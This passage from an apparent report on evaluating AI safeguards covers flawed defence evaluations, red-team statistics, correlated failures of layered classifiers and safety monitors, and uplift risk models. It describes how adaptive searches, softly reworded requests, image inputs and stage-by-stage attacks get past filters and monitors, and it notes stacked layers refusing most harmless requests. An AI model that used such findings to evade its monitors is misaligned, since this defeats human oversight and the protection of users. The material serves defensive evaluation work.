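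The defence ECSO checks a model's answer and can replace it with a new one. In its best case, ECSO appeared to lower the attack success rate by 63 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only the information a deployed defender would have, the reduction shrank to 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

That was the most extreme of seven combinations of model and attack, and the researchers had collected the two sets of results on different days. To rule out changes in the models over time as the cause, they repeated four of the combinations, running both versions of the test in the same period. The plain request still inflated the benefit by 23 to 49 points, so the effect is real, though the most extreme figure is probably too high.

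WildGuard, a simple filter, showed the same pattern. It blocked 28 to 30 of 100 attacks when it received the disguised requests and 98 when it received the plain ones.

The published code for ECSO has a single field for the prompt, so it can't separate what the attacker sent from what the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in four other sets of test code, and they don't attribute the problem to carelessness. A team that copies the code faithfully will get the inflated result without choosing to. The company can check for this by logging exactly what each filter receives during the test and comparing it with the log from the live service.

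That comparison would also reveal inputs that never reach a filter. Two text-only filters blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but blocked none when Zhang and colleagues sent the same requests as images, without disguising them. On a model that mostly answered such requests, image attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no filter and about as often with either text filter. A filter that could process images cut this to 2%. If the company adds image uploads to its assistant after the evaluation, the earlier results for a text filter don't cover them.

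A mismatch can also make a product look worse than it is. Shi and colleagues attacked the Gemini model without the other protections that surround it in Google's products, and they assumed that the malicious email or calendar entry always reached the model, so the 94.6% success rate does not apply to those products. When they followed the untrusted material with an instruction not to reveal private information, the success rate in the same scenario fell to 6.2%. That instruction could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

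Results for different versions of a system are easy to mix up. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 3,000 hours of red-teaming on Constitutional Classifiers were spent on a prototype. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of real traffic than the unprotected service. Quoting the two figures together wrongly suggests that one version was shown to be both very hard to break and barely noticeable to customers.

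Account bans, for example, can make it impractical to test the complete service. A company that tests its safeguards separately needs to justify how it combines the results, since one attack may get past several safeguards.

### How often developers of defences run such tests

Few published defences come with this kind of evidence. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI models that companies offer as online services. Twenty of the defences they covered aim to keep a model to its rules when someone attacks it with jailbreaks, injected instructions or harmful training data. Five of these had a full adapted evaluation, seven had a partial one, and eight had none.

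The boundaries between these groups are a little uncertain. When a second researcher independently classified a sample of the studies, the two researchers agreed less often on this point than on any other, though agreement was still reasonable (Cohen's kappa of 0.71). The 20 defences are a selection of prominent work, so the share across the whole field could differ.

Even an adapted evaluation doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will hold. Zhou and colleagues note that the developers of one defence, Circuit Breakers, had tested it against a wide range of attacks, including adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues later attacked it with a 100% success rate. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem with image classifiers, where developers often didn't attack their own defences hard enough. The company would do well to bring in people who gain something from breaking its safeguards.

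The survey also found that only 15 of the 50 defences of all kinds had been tested on a live commercial service, while 45 of the 70 studies of attacks and measurements included such a test. If the company buys a filter because of its published results, it will probably be the first to find out how the filter performs in a setup like its own.

### What zero successes prove

The upper limits given earlier, for tests in which every attack fails, come from a short calculation. If each of n attempts has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

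(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 1%.

An attacker can keep trying, so a 1% success rate per attempt gives somebody who makes 300 attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The company might want to show that this person's overall chance is at most 5%. The success rate per attempt would then have to be below about 0.017%, and the red team would need around 17,500 attempts without a success to show that. For the same 5% limit, the red team always needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make.

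The attempts are also rarely independent. If ten testers each have one idea and try 30 variations of it, their 300 attempts may amount to only ten independent tests. If all ten fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 26%.

A bigger problem is that p changes as attackers learn. When Nasr and colleagues used an automated attacker on a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker's early attempts scored badly. Partway through, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. The early failures were almost useless for predicting the later success rate.

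Their results for GPT-5 Mini with MELON show how this could mislead a company. The search succeeded in 71% of the scenarios within 800 attempts, taking a median of 110 attempts when it succeeded. A test that stopped after 100 attempts would have recorded only failures in at least half of the scenarios that the search eventually broke. For each of those, the formula would have given an upper bound of about 3%.

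Increasing n does not fix this, because the bound applies only to attempts like the ones the red team made, not to attacks based on a new idea. The company can use the formula to rule out bold claims from small tests. A claim about a determined attacker also needs evidence of how capable the red team was, how long it worked, and whether it was still making progress when it stopped.

### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

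Zhou and colleagues recommend that testers give the attacker full knowledge of the defence. A company could reasonably object that a lone novice won't have the source code, see a filter's confidence scores, or be able to run thousands of attempts without losing the account. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers much of this help, including large amounts of computing power, to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it would be. A company that treated their percentages as forecasts for a lone novice would overestimate the risk and might withhold a useful product unnecessarily.

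Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details, so the information helped, but most of the successes didn't depend on it. Participants in the public competition weren't told which defences they faced, or whether there were any, and they still succeeded in every scenario. Unlike most real attackers, however, they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked.

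Safeguards are also hard to keep secret, because employees leave, researchers publish, and users compare notes about what gets blocked. If a company's safeguards work only while attackers don't know about them, the company has to claim in its safety case that attackers won't find out for as long as the service runs. It would need evidence for that claim and a plan for when attackers do find out.

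The practical approach is to run both tests, giving one team everything and the other only what the novice could plausibly get. If the informed team fails after a serious effort, the company doesn't have to argue about secrecy. If the informed team succeeds and the other fails, the difference shows how much the company is relying on secrecy. The company can then decide whether to fix the weakness or accept it and watch for signs that the method has leaked. If both teams succeed, the attacker's knowledge doesn't affect the decision.

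## How defence layers fail together

A request to the company's assistant passes through an input classifier, then the model's own refusal training, then an output classifier. A harmful answer gets out only if all three layers fail. The company can multiply the layers' miss rates to estimate how often this happens only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that has beaten one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next. In that case, if each layer misses 10% of attacks in its own test, one attack in 1,000 would succeed.

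### The joint breach rate

A layer is breached when an attack gets past it. For two layers that judge the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the rate at which both fail:

joint breach rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the breach rates of the two layers, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the layers always fail on the same inputs. If both layers miss 10% of attacks, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

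| Correlation ρ | Both layers fail | Second layer's miss rate on attacks that beat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.6, more than six times as many attacks get through as the company would expect from multiplying.

The correlation between two layers' failures is hard to interpret when the layers have different breach rates. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 20%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.46. At that value, every attack that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker layer adds no protection. The company should therefore report the joint breach rate as well as the correlation.

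The formula also covers only two layers. With three, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three fail, so the company has to count those failures directly. This requires a test mode in which every request goes through all the layers, even after one has blocked it. In normal operation, the model doesn't answer a request that the input classifier blocks, so the output classifier has nothing to check.

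### Why separately built layers miss the same attacks

Engineers who build safety-critical systems have long used redundant components, so that one can catch what another misses. Research found that the reliability of these systems depends on how often the components fail together, not just on how good each one is. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) concludes that some basic insights from this work apply to security, and examines what "independence" between layers of defence contributes.

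Two layers can fail together without sharing any code or data, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose both layers catch all of the easiest 80% of attacks, and each independently misses half of the remaining 20%. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. A quarter of the hard attacks get past both layers. That is 5% of all attacks, five times the 1% you would get by multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates.

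Attackers make this worse because they look for weaknesses that the layers share. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the older reliability models assume a fixed, though possibly unknown, mix of inputs. An attacker can change the mix, which changes ρ. A low correlation measured against a weak attacker may therefore overstate how diverse the layers would be against a stronger one.

The direct alternative is to test the whole system until it has run long enough without failing. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, note that this does not use the system's redundancy. It can also require a very large test. To support the claim that at most one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the company would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success, whereas a few hundred are enough to estimate a 10% miss rate for one layer. Multiplying the layers' miss rates is tempting because it seems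 to support the same claim with only the smaller tests.

### Three different measurements

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that researchers often confuse:

| Quantity | What the tester does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Attacks each layer separately, with prompts made for that layer | Whether an attacker can reach the same harmful goals past each layer |
| Shared inputs | Gives the same prompts to every layer | Whether the layers fail on the same prompt |
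| Assembled stack | Attacks all the layers at once | What an attacker can achieve against the deployed service |

Suppose the assistant has a filter that blocks garbled text and a classifier that judges requests by their meaning. A fluent request might get past the filter, and a garbled version of it might get past the classifier. An attacker could then get past either layer in pursuit of the same goal, so the layers' failures overlap completely when counted by goal. But neither version would get past both layers, because the classifier would catch the fluent one and the filter would catch the garbled one.

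The formula for the joint breach rate applies only when the layers are tested on the same inputs. Even then, it doesn't predict how the assembled stack will perform under attack, because an attacker will search for a prompt that is fluent and also looks harmless to the classifier. Some layers also change the input to later ones, for example by adding instructions to the prompt.

### Seven layers around a small model

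Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. They put seven safeguards around it:

- a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies requests and answers
- two filters that check the surface of the text
- two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a voting method that runs several altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority.

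They attacked each safeguard on 100 harmful requests, using an automated search that knew which safeguard it faced, and repeated the whole process three times. They then did the same with a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Safeguard | Automated search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
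| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Voting over altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Each of the other four | 72–75% | 21–24% |

The rewriting attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts, which may explain why it did worse in most rows. But that difference can't explain why it succeeded about six times as often against the guard model.

Compared with no defence, the guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% against the automated search, but only from 22% to 19% against rewriting. This comparison slightly understates the guard's benefit, because attacks on a safeguard got more search than attacks on the bare model. The instruction to refuse gave no benefit against the automated search but had the best result against rewriting. A company that could use only one of the seven defences would choose differently depending on which attack it had tested.

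Under the automated search, safeguards failed on the same requests mostly because some requests were much easier to get answered than others. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same search against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair was distinguishable from that level, so the correlations alone don't show that the safeguards have similar weaknesses. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the average correlation.

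The company therefore can't take a high correlation as evidence that two layers share a design flaw, or assume that replacing one would help. The joint failures are just as harmful whatever causes them.

**Shared inputs.** Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the undefended model on the same prompts, which makes inactive layers easy to spot.

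Finally, they attacked several assembled stacks and compared the results with an estimate from the separate tests of each layer. The estimate counts a request as breached only if the attacks on every layer in the stack succeeded for that request.

| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Measured | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
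| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

The differences for the full stack are too small to support a conclusion. For the six-layer stack and the four pairs tested, the measured rate was 7 to 10 percentage points above the estimate, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates would have given a much worse estimate, about 14% compared with the measured 57.3%. Each rate includes the effect of the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times. With this method, six layers that do nothing would appear to cut the attack success rate from 74% to 16%.

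Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between estimate and measurement to interactions between layers, but luck in the search could also produce much of it. By the formula above, if two separate runs against the undefended model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. That matches the estimate for the two probes, even though the undefended model has no defence layers. Whatever the cause, an estimate from separate attacks made these stacks look safer than they were.

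Combining the layers also made the system worse for ordinary users. Of 100 harmless requests, the undefended model refused 8, and 60 were refused by at least one layer when each was tested alone. Together, the layers refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. A company that only tested each layer separately would have missed these 23 false refusals.

These results come from weak models. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is also a small model from 2023 but refuses more readily. The automated search succeeded on only 15% of requests even without safeguards, and on none of 300 attempts against all seven layers. Too few attacks succeeded to estimate the correlations reliably, but the six-layer stack still let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% implied by the separate tests.

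The experiment's method of measuring correlation works best on safeguards that fail often, while a company deciding on a release mostly wants to know about safeguards that rarely fail. The tests covered only single messages, and the paper cautions that its results don't show the same pattern for frontier models or companies' private safeguards. The experiment is good evidence against combining separate test results, but the company can't use it to predict the correlation in its own service.

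Attackers may also be able to defeat layered safeguards one layer at a time. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence.

### Seven monitors with one false-alarm budget

Layers can fail together even when nobody is trying to defeat them. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, without changing what it asked for. The model under test, Gemma-4-31B-IT, received each version eight times. At least once in those eight attempts, it answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

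Karne then tested seven monitors. Four read the text of the request, and three read the model's internal activity. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. All seven were more likely to catch requests the model refused than requests it answered.

The model's refusals are also a defence layer, and they tended to fail on the same requests as one of the probes. That probe missed 55% of the indirect requests, and the model answered 53% of them. If these failures were independent, about 29% of the requests would have got past both. About 41% did, because the probe missed 78% of the requests that the model answered. Karne's explanation is that models and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so both are less likely to catch a softly worded request.

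To see whether a second monitor would help, Karne looked at 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them while flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. The best pair, in which either monitor could raise the alarm, missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. When the best single monitor was loosened to flag 1.8% as well, it missed 116, so the second monitor accounted for only eight of the pair's 45 extra catches.

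Karne then held each pair to the same 1% false-alarm limit as a single monitor, so each monitor in the pair had to flag requests less readily. None of the 21 possible pairs then beat the best single monitor. The best pair missed 163 requests, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same request more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The excess was modest, at most 23 of the 344 requests. If the best pair's failures had been independent, the pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than the 153 for one monitor. The disappointing result therefore seems to come mostly from the stricter thresholds and partly from correlated failures. All 344 requests also had a soft version that the model answered, so comparing them with one another probably hides some of what the monitors have in common.

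How the company combines the monitors matters too. When Karne averaged the two scores instead of flagging a request if either monitor flagged it, one pair beat the best single monitor, missing 133 requests, but no other pair did. Under the either-flags rule, the 95% interval for the best pair is 145 to 180 missed requests, so a small benefit is also possible.

Retraining a guard may be an easier way to fix a shared blind spot than adding another monitor. Karne retrained one guard on all three wordings of harmful and harmless requests. On requests it hadn't seen in training, the guard then caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests that the model answers, up from 24%. But it flagged about 9% of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to "kill" a computer program, up from 0.4%.

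Karne's tests used reworded requests, not an attacker who adapted to the monitors, so a determined attacker could evade them more often. All the requests were single messages in English, and language models did the rewording, although two people checked a sample.

### Layers that work in different ways

If two classifiers tend to miss the same requests, a layer that works differently may be a better backup. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this with checks that approve or block an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. It compared four language models acting as judges with a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked.

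| Pair | Each alone misses | Predicted if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed the same action almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Both judges came from the same company, but Yang found no clear advantage in pairing judges from different companies. The rules and the judge missed the same action about as often as expected for independent misses.

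That is encouraging for a company that combines different kinds of layers, but it doesn't show that the layers fail independently. Only seven of the 560 actions got past both the rules and the judge, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang had planned a formal test of independence, and the data didn't pass it.

The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, which they weren't written for. An independent layer is little use as a backup if it misses half the dangerous actions that reach it. Yang's test also had no adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the safeguard that used no model, a check for unusual text, blocked none of the prompts designed to get past it.

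Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. When Yang added more rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A supplier could truthfully advertise the lower miss rate while the company's service let through as many dangerous actions as before.

The company also has to decide what counts as a miss. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. That judge missed 1.4% of the actions if referrals count as catches, but 9.8% if nobody is available to review them. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on this choice, and each time, counting referrals as catches made the judge that referred most often look better.

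### Testing bans, identity checks and patching separately

It is generally best to attack all the defence layers together, but account bans can make this impractical. Clymer and colleagues have a second red team measure how long it takes to replace a banned account, then add those hours to the main team's total.

Suppose a red-team member spends 200 hours getting a full set of answers and would have been banned six times. If the other team needs an average of 15 hours to open a new account, the total cost is:

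200 + (6 × 15) = 290 hours

This avoids one problem with multiplying success rates because the main test records how many bans each attack would cause. An attack that the classifiers never detect causes few bans, so it gets few extra hours. If the company instead added the average number of extra hours to every attack, it would overestimate the protection against the attacks that its classifiers miss.

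Clymer and colleagues require both tests to be conservative, meaning they should understate the effort a real attacker would need. The safeguards in the main test can't be stronger than the deployed ones, and the team that tests identity checks has to be as capable and well motivated as the main red team. Red-team members must also lose something when they trigger a ban, or they'd have no reason to avoid one.

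Adding the times can still overstate how long an attack takes. If a novice can buy verified accounts, a ban costs money but hardly any time, so the company should count the price instead of 15 hours. If one method beats both safeguards, the attacker has to do the work only once. For instance, someone who takes over a trusted business customer's account might avoid the identity checks and also face weaker filters.

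Separate teams also can't show whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Suppose half of attackers need 50 hours to get past the filters and the other half need 350. Suppose also that half need 10 hours to deal with bans and the other half need 170. The average total is 290 hours whether or not the two skills are related. But if the same people are fast at both, half of attackers finish in 60 hours, and if the skills are unrelated, only a quarter do. The company can plan for the worse case, or ask some red-team members to attempt both tasks.

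Patching, in which the developer updates the safeguards to stop known jailbreaks, has a different problem. If red-team members rarely find a jailbreak, there are few chances to test patching, and the result depends on a few lucky discoveries. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak found and giving them to different members of the red team. The developer can then see how patching performs in many cases instead of one. But because these versions come from the same discovery, one patch might stop all of them and still do nothing against a jailbreak based on a new idea.

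Clymer and colleagues say the developer should also train on red-team requests only through the patching process. Other training on these requests could make the safeguards good at stopping this particular red team and no one else.

These defences work best when causing harm takes many requests over days or weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough. An attacker who needs a single answer may get it before the first ban or the next patch, so the company shouldn't assume that either makes the attack take longer.

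### What a correlated layer is still worth

None of this means that a company should rely on one layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through:

reduction = p₁ × (1 − second layer's miss rate on attacks that beat the first)

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.6, adding the second layer lowers the share of attacks that succeed by 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 3.6 percentage points. Of every 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, and the second stops 36 of those. It would stop 90 if the failures were independent, but 36 is still more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

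The second layer also makes attackers work longer. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about ten on average to get past the first layer alone and about 16 to get past both. The company can include those extra attempts when it estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

Layers can also make up for each other's weaknesses against different attackers. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard model was strong against the automated search but weak against rewriting, and the reverse was true of the instruction to refuse. A company that expects both kinds of attack has a good reason to use both safeguards, even if each one doesn't look worthwhile against the attack it handles poorly.

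The drawbacks of another layer can still outweigh its benefits. Each layer adds expense and delay, and it may refuse legitimate requests, like the stack that turned away 83% of harmless ones. Before adding a layer, the company should check how much more an existing layer would catch if it were allowed the same number of extra false alarms. In Karne's test, the second monitor's advantage in that comparison was eight requests out of 344.

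## Converting attack effort into expected harm

Suppose the company's tests show that a novice spends two days getting past the safeguards for every day of work the assistant helps with. Whether that is enough protection depends on how long novices keep trying, how many of them try, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Clymer and colleagues combine these factors in an "uplift model", which converts the red team's hours into expected harm per year.

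The company won't need to model expected harm when the result is obvious. For example, if getting answers out of the assistant takes more time than the answers would save, experts can judge without a calculation that a novice gains little.

### The inputs

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgment |
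| f(t) | How the time that novices spend is distributed | Expert judgment |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert judgment |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the pre-mitigation assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day to the pre-mitigation assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

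To measure E(r), the developer grades each answer the red team obtains on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the pre-mitigation assistant's answer. The grades produce a curve for each red team member, showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours, including the hours added for account bans. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates beyond the end of the test. E(r) is the only one of the seven inputs that comes from testing the safeguards.

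### How evasion cost shifts the success curve

The model assumes that a novice facing safeguards makes the same progress as one without them, but later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the number of days a novice would take to make r requests to the pre-mitigation assistant. At three requests a day, 90 requests take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests adds 60 days, a novice who would have had a 2% chance of success after 30 days has that chance after 90 days instead.

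In this model, the safeguards reduce the risk only because some novices give up before they have made enough progress. They are therefore much less effective against people who are prepared to spend a year trying.

The risk in each case is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant. The correct curve for the risk without any assistant is p_none, although the paper's equation uses p_pre, which contradicts the paper's own definitions.

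### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, novices make 10 attempts a year, and each success causes 1,000 units of damage, where a unit could be one death or a million dollars.

| Time spent | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 180 days | 10% | 4% | 20% | 5% |
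| Average | | 0.7% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Risk per year | | 70 units | 560 units | 140 units |

With safeguards, for instance, the average chance of success is (0.6 × 0.005) + (0.3 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.05), or 0.014. Multiplying this by 10 attempts and 1,000 units gives an expected harm of 140 units.

Releasing the assistant would add 490 units a year without safeguards and 70 with them, so the safeguards remove about 86% of the uplift. The success rates fit novices losing two days to the safeguards for every day of productive work, which leaves them with a third of the progress. A novice therefore has the same 2% chance of success after 90 days with safeguards as after 30 days without them.

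Changing one input at a time shows which inputs the result depends on. For days with no success rate in the table, these figures use linear interpolation between the known points.

| Change | Risk without the assistant | Risk with safeguards | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 140 | 70 |
| 20 attempts a year instead of 10 | 140 | 280 | 140 |
| Success without the assistant is half as likely | 35 | 140 | 105 |
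| Novices lose one day per working day instead of two | 70 | 238 | 168 |
| A shared method removes the evasion cost | 70 | 560 | 490 |

Uplift rises in proportion to the number of attempts, but halving the effort needed for evasion more than doubles it. The assistant will look safer than it is if experts overestimate what novices can do without it. To be cautious, the company should therefore err on the low side for success without the assistant (p_none) and on the high side for a and D.

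The average time lost to evading safeguards can also be misleading. Suppose half of novices lose no time and the other half lose four days for every day of work. The average is still two days, but the uplift is about 250 instead of 70, because the first half face no real barrier. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random variable, so their model can account for these differences if the company enters the full distribution of red-team results.

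The equation can also produce a success rate that is too low. If novices lost five days for every day they worked, someone who spent 180 days would make 30 days of progress and have a 2% chance of success. Without the assistant, the same person would have a 4% chance. A sensible novice would stop using the assistant, so the company should use the higher of the two chances. Otherwise it would credit the assistant with making some attackers less dangerous.

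### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that the developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | How it could fail | A more cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | The assistant makes a quick attempt possible | Count shorter attempts |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they start evenly through the year | News of a jailbreak prompts a surge | Use a higher number and model a surge |
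| Attempts are independent | Novices share methods | Give every novice the fastest red-team member's evasion time |
| The assistant affects risk only by changing how long success takes | It also attracts more novices or makes successes more damaging | Use a higher a and D when the assistant is available |
| Safeguards don't change which requests novices make, or their order | Novices skip the best-protected requests | Let the red team choose the easiest requests |
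| Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | Some stages need more requests than others | Test a range of rates |

An estimate of expected harm doesn't always require attempts to be independent. Ten attempts a year with an average success rate of 1.4% produce 0.14 expected successes, even if successes tend to cluster. But the estimate will be too low if one novice's discovery makes the others more likely to succeed. If there is a 10% chance each year that a method leaks on the first day and stays unfixed, expected uplift is (0.9 × 70) + (0.1 × 490), or 112 units. Fixing the leak promptly would lower that figure.

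The assumption that the assistant affects only the time needed is harder to defend, since easier attacks may tempt more people. If the assistant's release raises the number of attempts from 10 to 12, risk with the assistant rises to 168 units while risk without it stays at 70, so uplift is 98. Putting 12 into the printed formula gives only 84, because it uses the same number of attempts in both cases. A cautious company needs two values of a, one with the assistant and one without.

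The example developer lets red-team members start with whichever requests they find easiest. A real novice would have to get answers in a useful order, so this overstates how fast the novice would progress. Clymer and colleagues also suggest scoring each member by the pathway stage where that member fulfilled the fewest requests. A member who extracted 40 easy answers for one stage and none for another would then get little credit.

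The cautious estimate of the request rate, Q, differs between two parts of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend an upper bound, which is cautious when the developer decides how many answers a red-team member can get before the safeguards update. In the equation, however, a higher Q means more time lost to evading safeguards for each day of progress. If the company assumes three requests a day when novices need only 1.5, it will count two lost days per working day instead of one, and estimate an uplift of 70 when the correct figure is 168.

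The effects of cautious choices also multiply. Doubling both a and D as a precaution raises the uplift from 70 to 280. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can become so conservative that they "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily.

### Why the model suits slow pathways

Safeguards have a large effect in the worked example because a novice has to get past them repeatedly for months. If the novice needed only a few answers and lost two days in total, the uplift would be about 472 units, compared with 490 without safeguards. The reduction is small because a two-day delay matters little to someone prepared to spend 30 days.

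A slow pathway also gives the developer time to respond. In the example, the developer has a month to correct a deployment once the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. A month is too long if an attacker can cause the harm in a week. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast pathways as an open problem.

If there are many routes to harm, experts will struggle to write a set of requests that represents them all. The developer could instead test a harm that is especially easy to get help with, or close to legitimate work, and argue that anyone who can't get the model's help with that harm won't get it with the others. The developer would need evidence for this argument, since a filter trained on one kind of request may be weak on another.

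For harms that need only a few requests, measures outside the product may reduce expected harm more than making safeguards harder to evade. Better-protected infrastructure, for example, could lower the damage per success or the chance of success, both with and without the assistant. Halving D in the worked example would halve the uplift to 35 units, however quickly novices got past the safeguards.

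### Other quantitative risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, lets AI affect more parts of the calculation. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Experts estimate each factor without AI and then with AI systems of increasing ability, each described by the hardest benchmark task it can solve. They give a best guess and a range, and a simulation draws repeatedly from the ranges to produce a distribution for total damage per year.

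*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. None of the four factors dominated across the nine, which is some evidence that AI affects more than the time an attack takes.

These estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so they describe risk before mitigation. Human experts supplied them for only one of the nine attacks. For the rest, the researchers had a language model play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results. For the attack that both estimated, the language model's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%.

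In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) account for how a developer releases a model by multiplying the expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for downloadable weights. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. To keep that below $1 billion, restrictions would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

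Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors themselves and cite no source for them. Their dollar figures also scale with an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their result for public access stays above $1 billion across that range, but this doesn't test their assumptions about how much AI adds. They also leave out the benefits of AI to defenders. They treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and say the calculation should not decide a release. For biological misuse, they found the evidence too thin to give a figure.

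The model by Clymer and colleagues is stronger on this point because it uses red-team measurements instead of a guess about how much the safeguards help. In its worked example, the safeguards reduce the uplift to a seventh of what it would be without them. But its other inputs can be just as uncertain as those used by Anterola and colleagues.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the expected harm from epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately. Its model starts with the number of people in three groups, one of which is biology PhDs with laboratory experience. It then estimates how many could succeed technically, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

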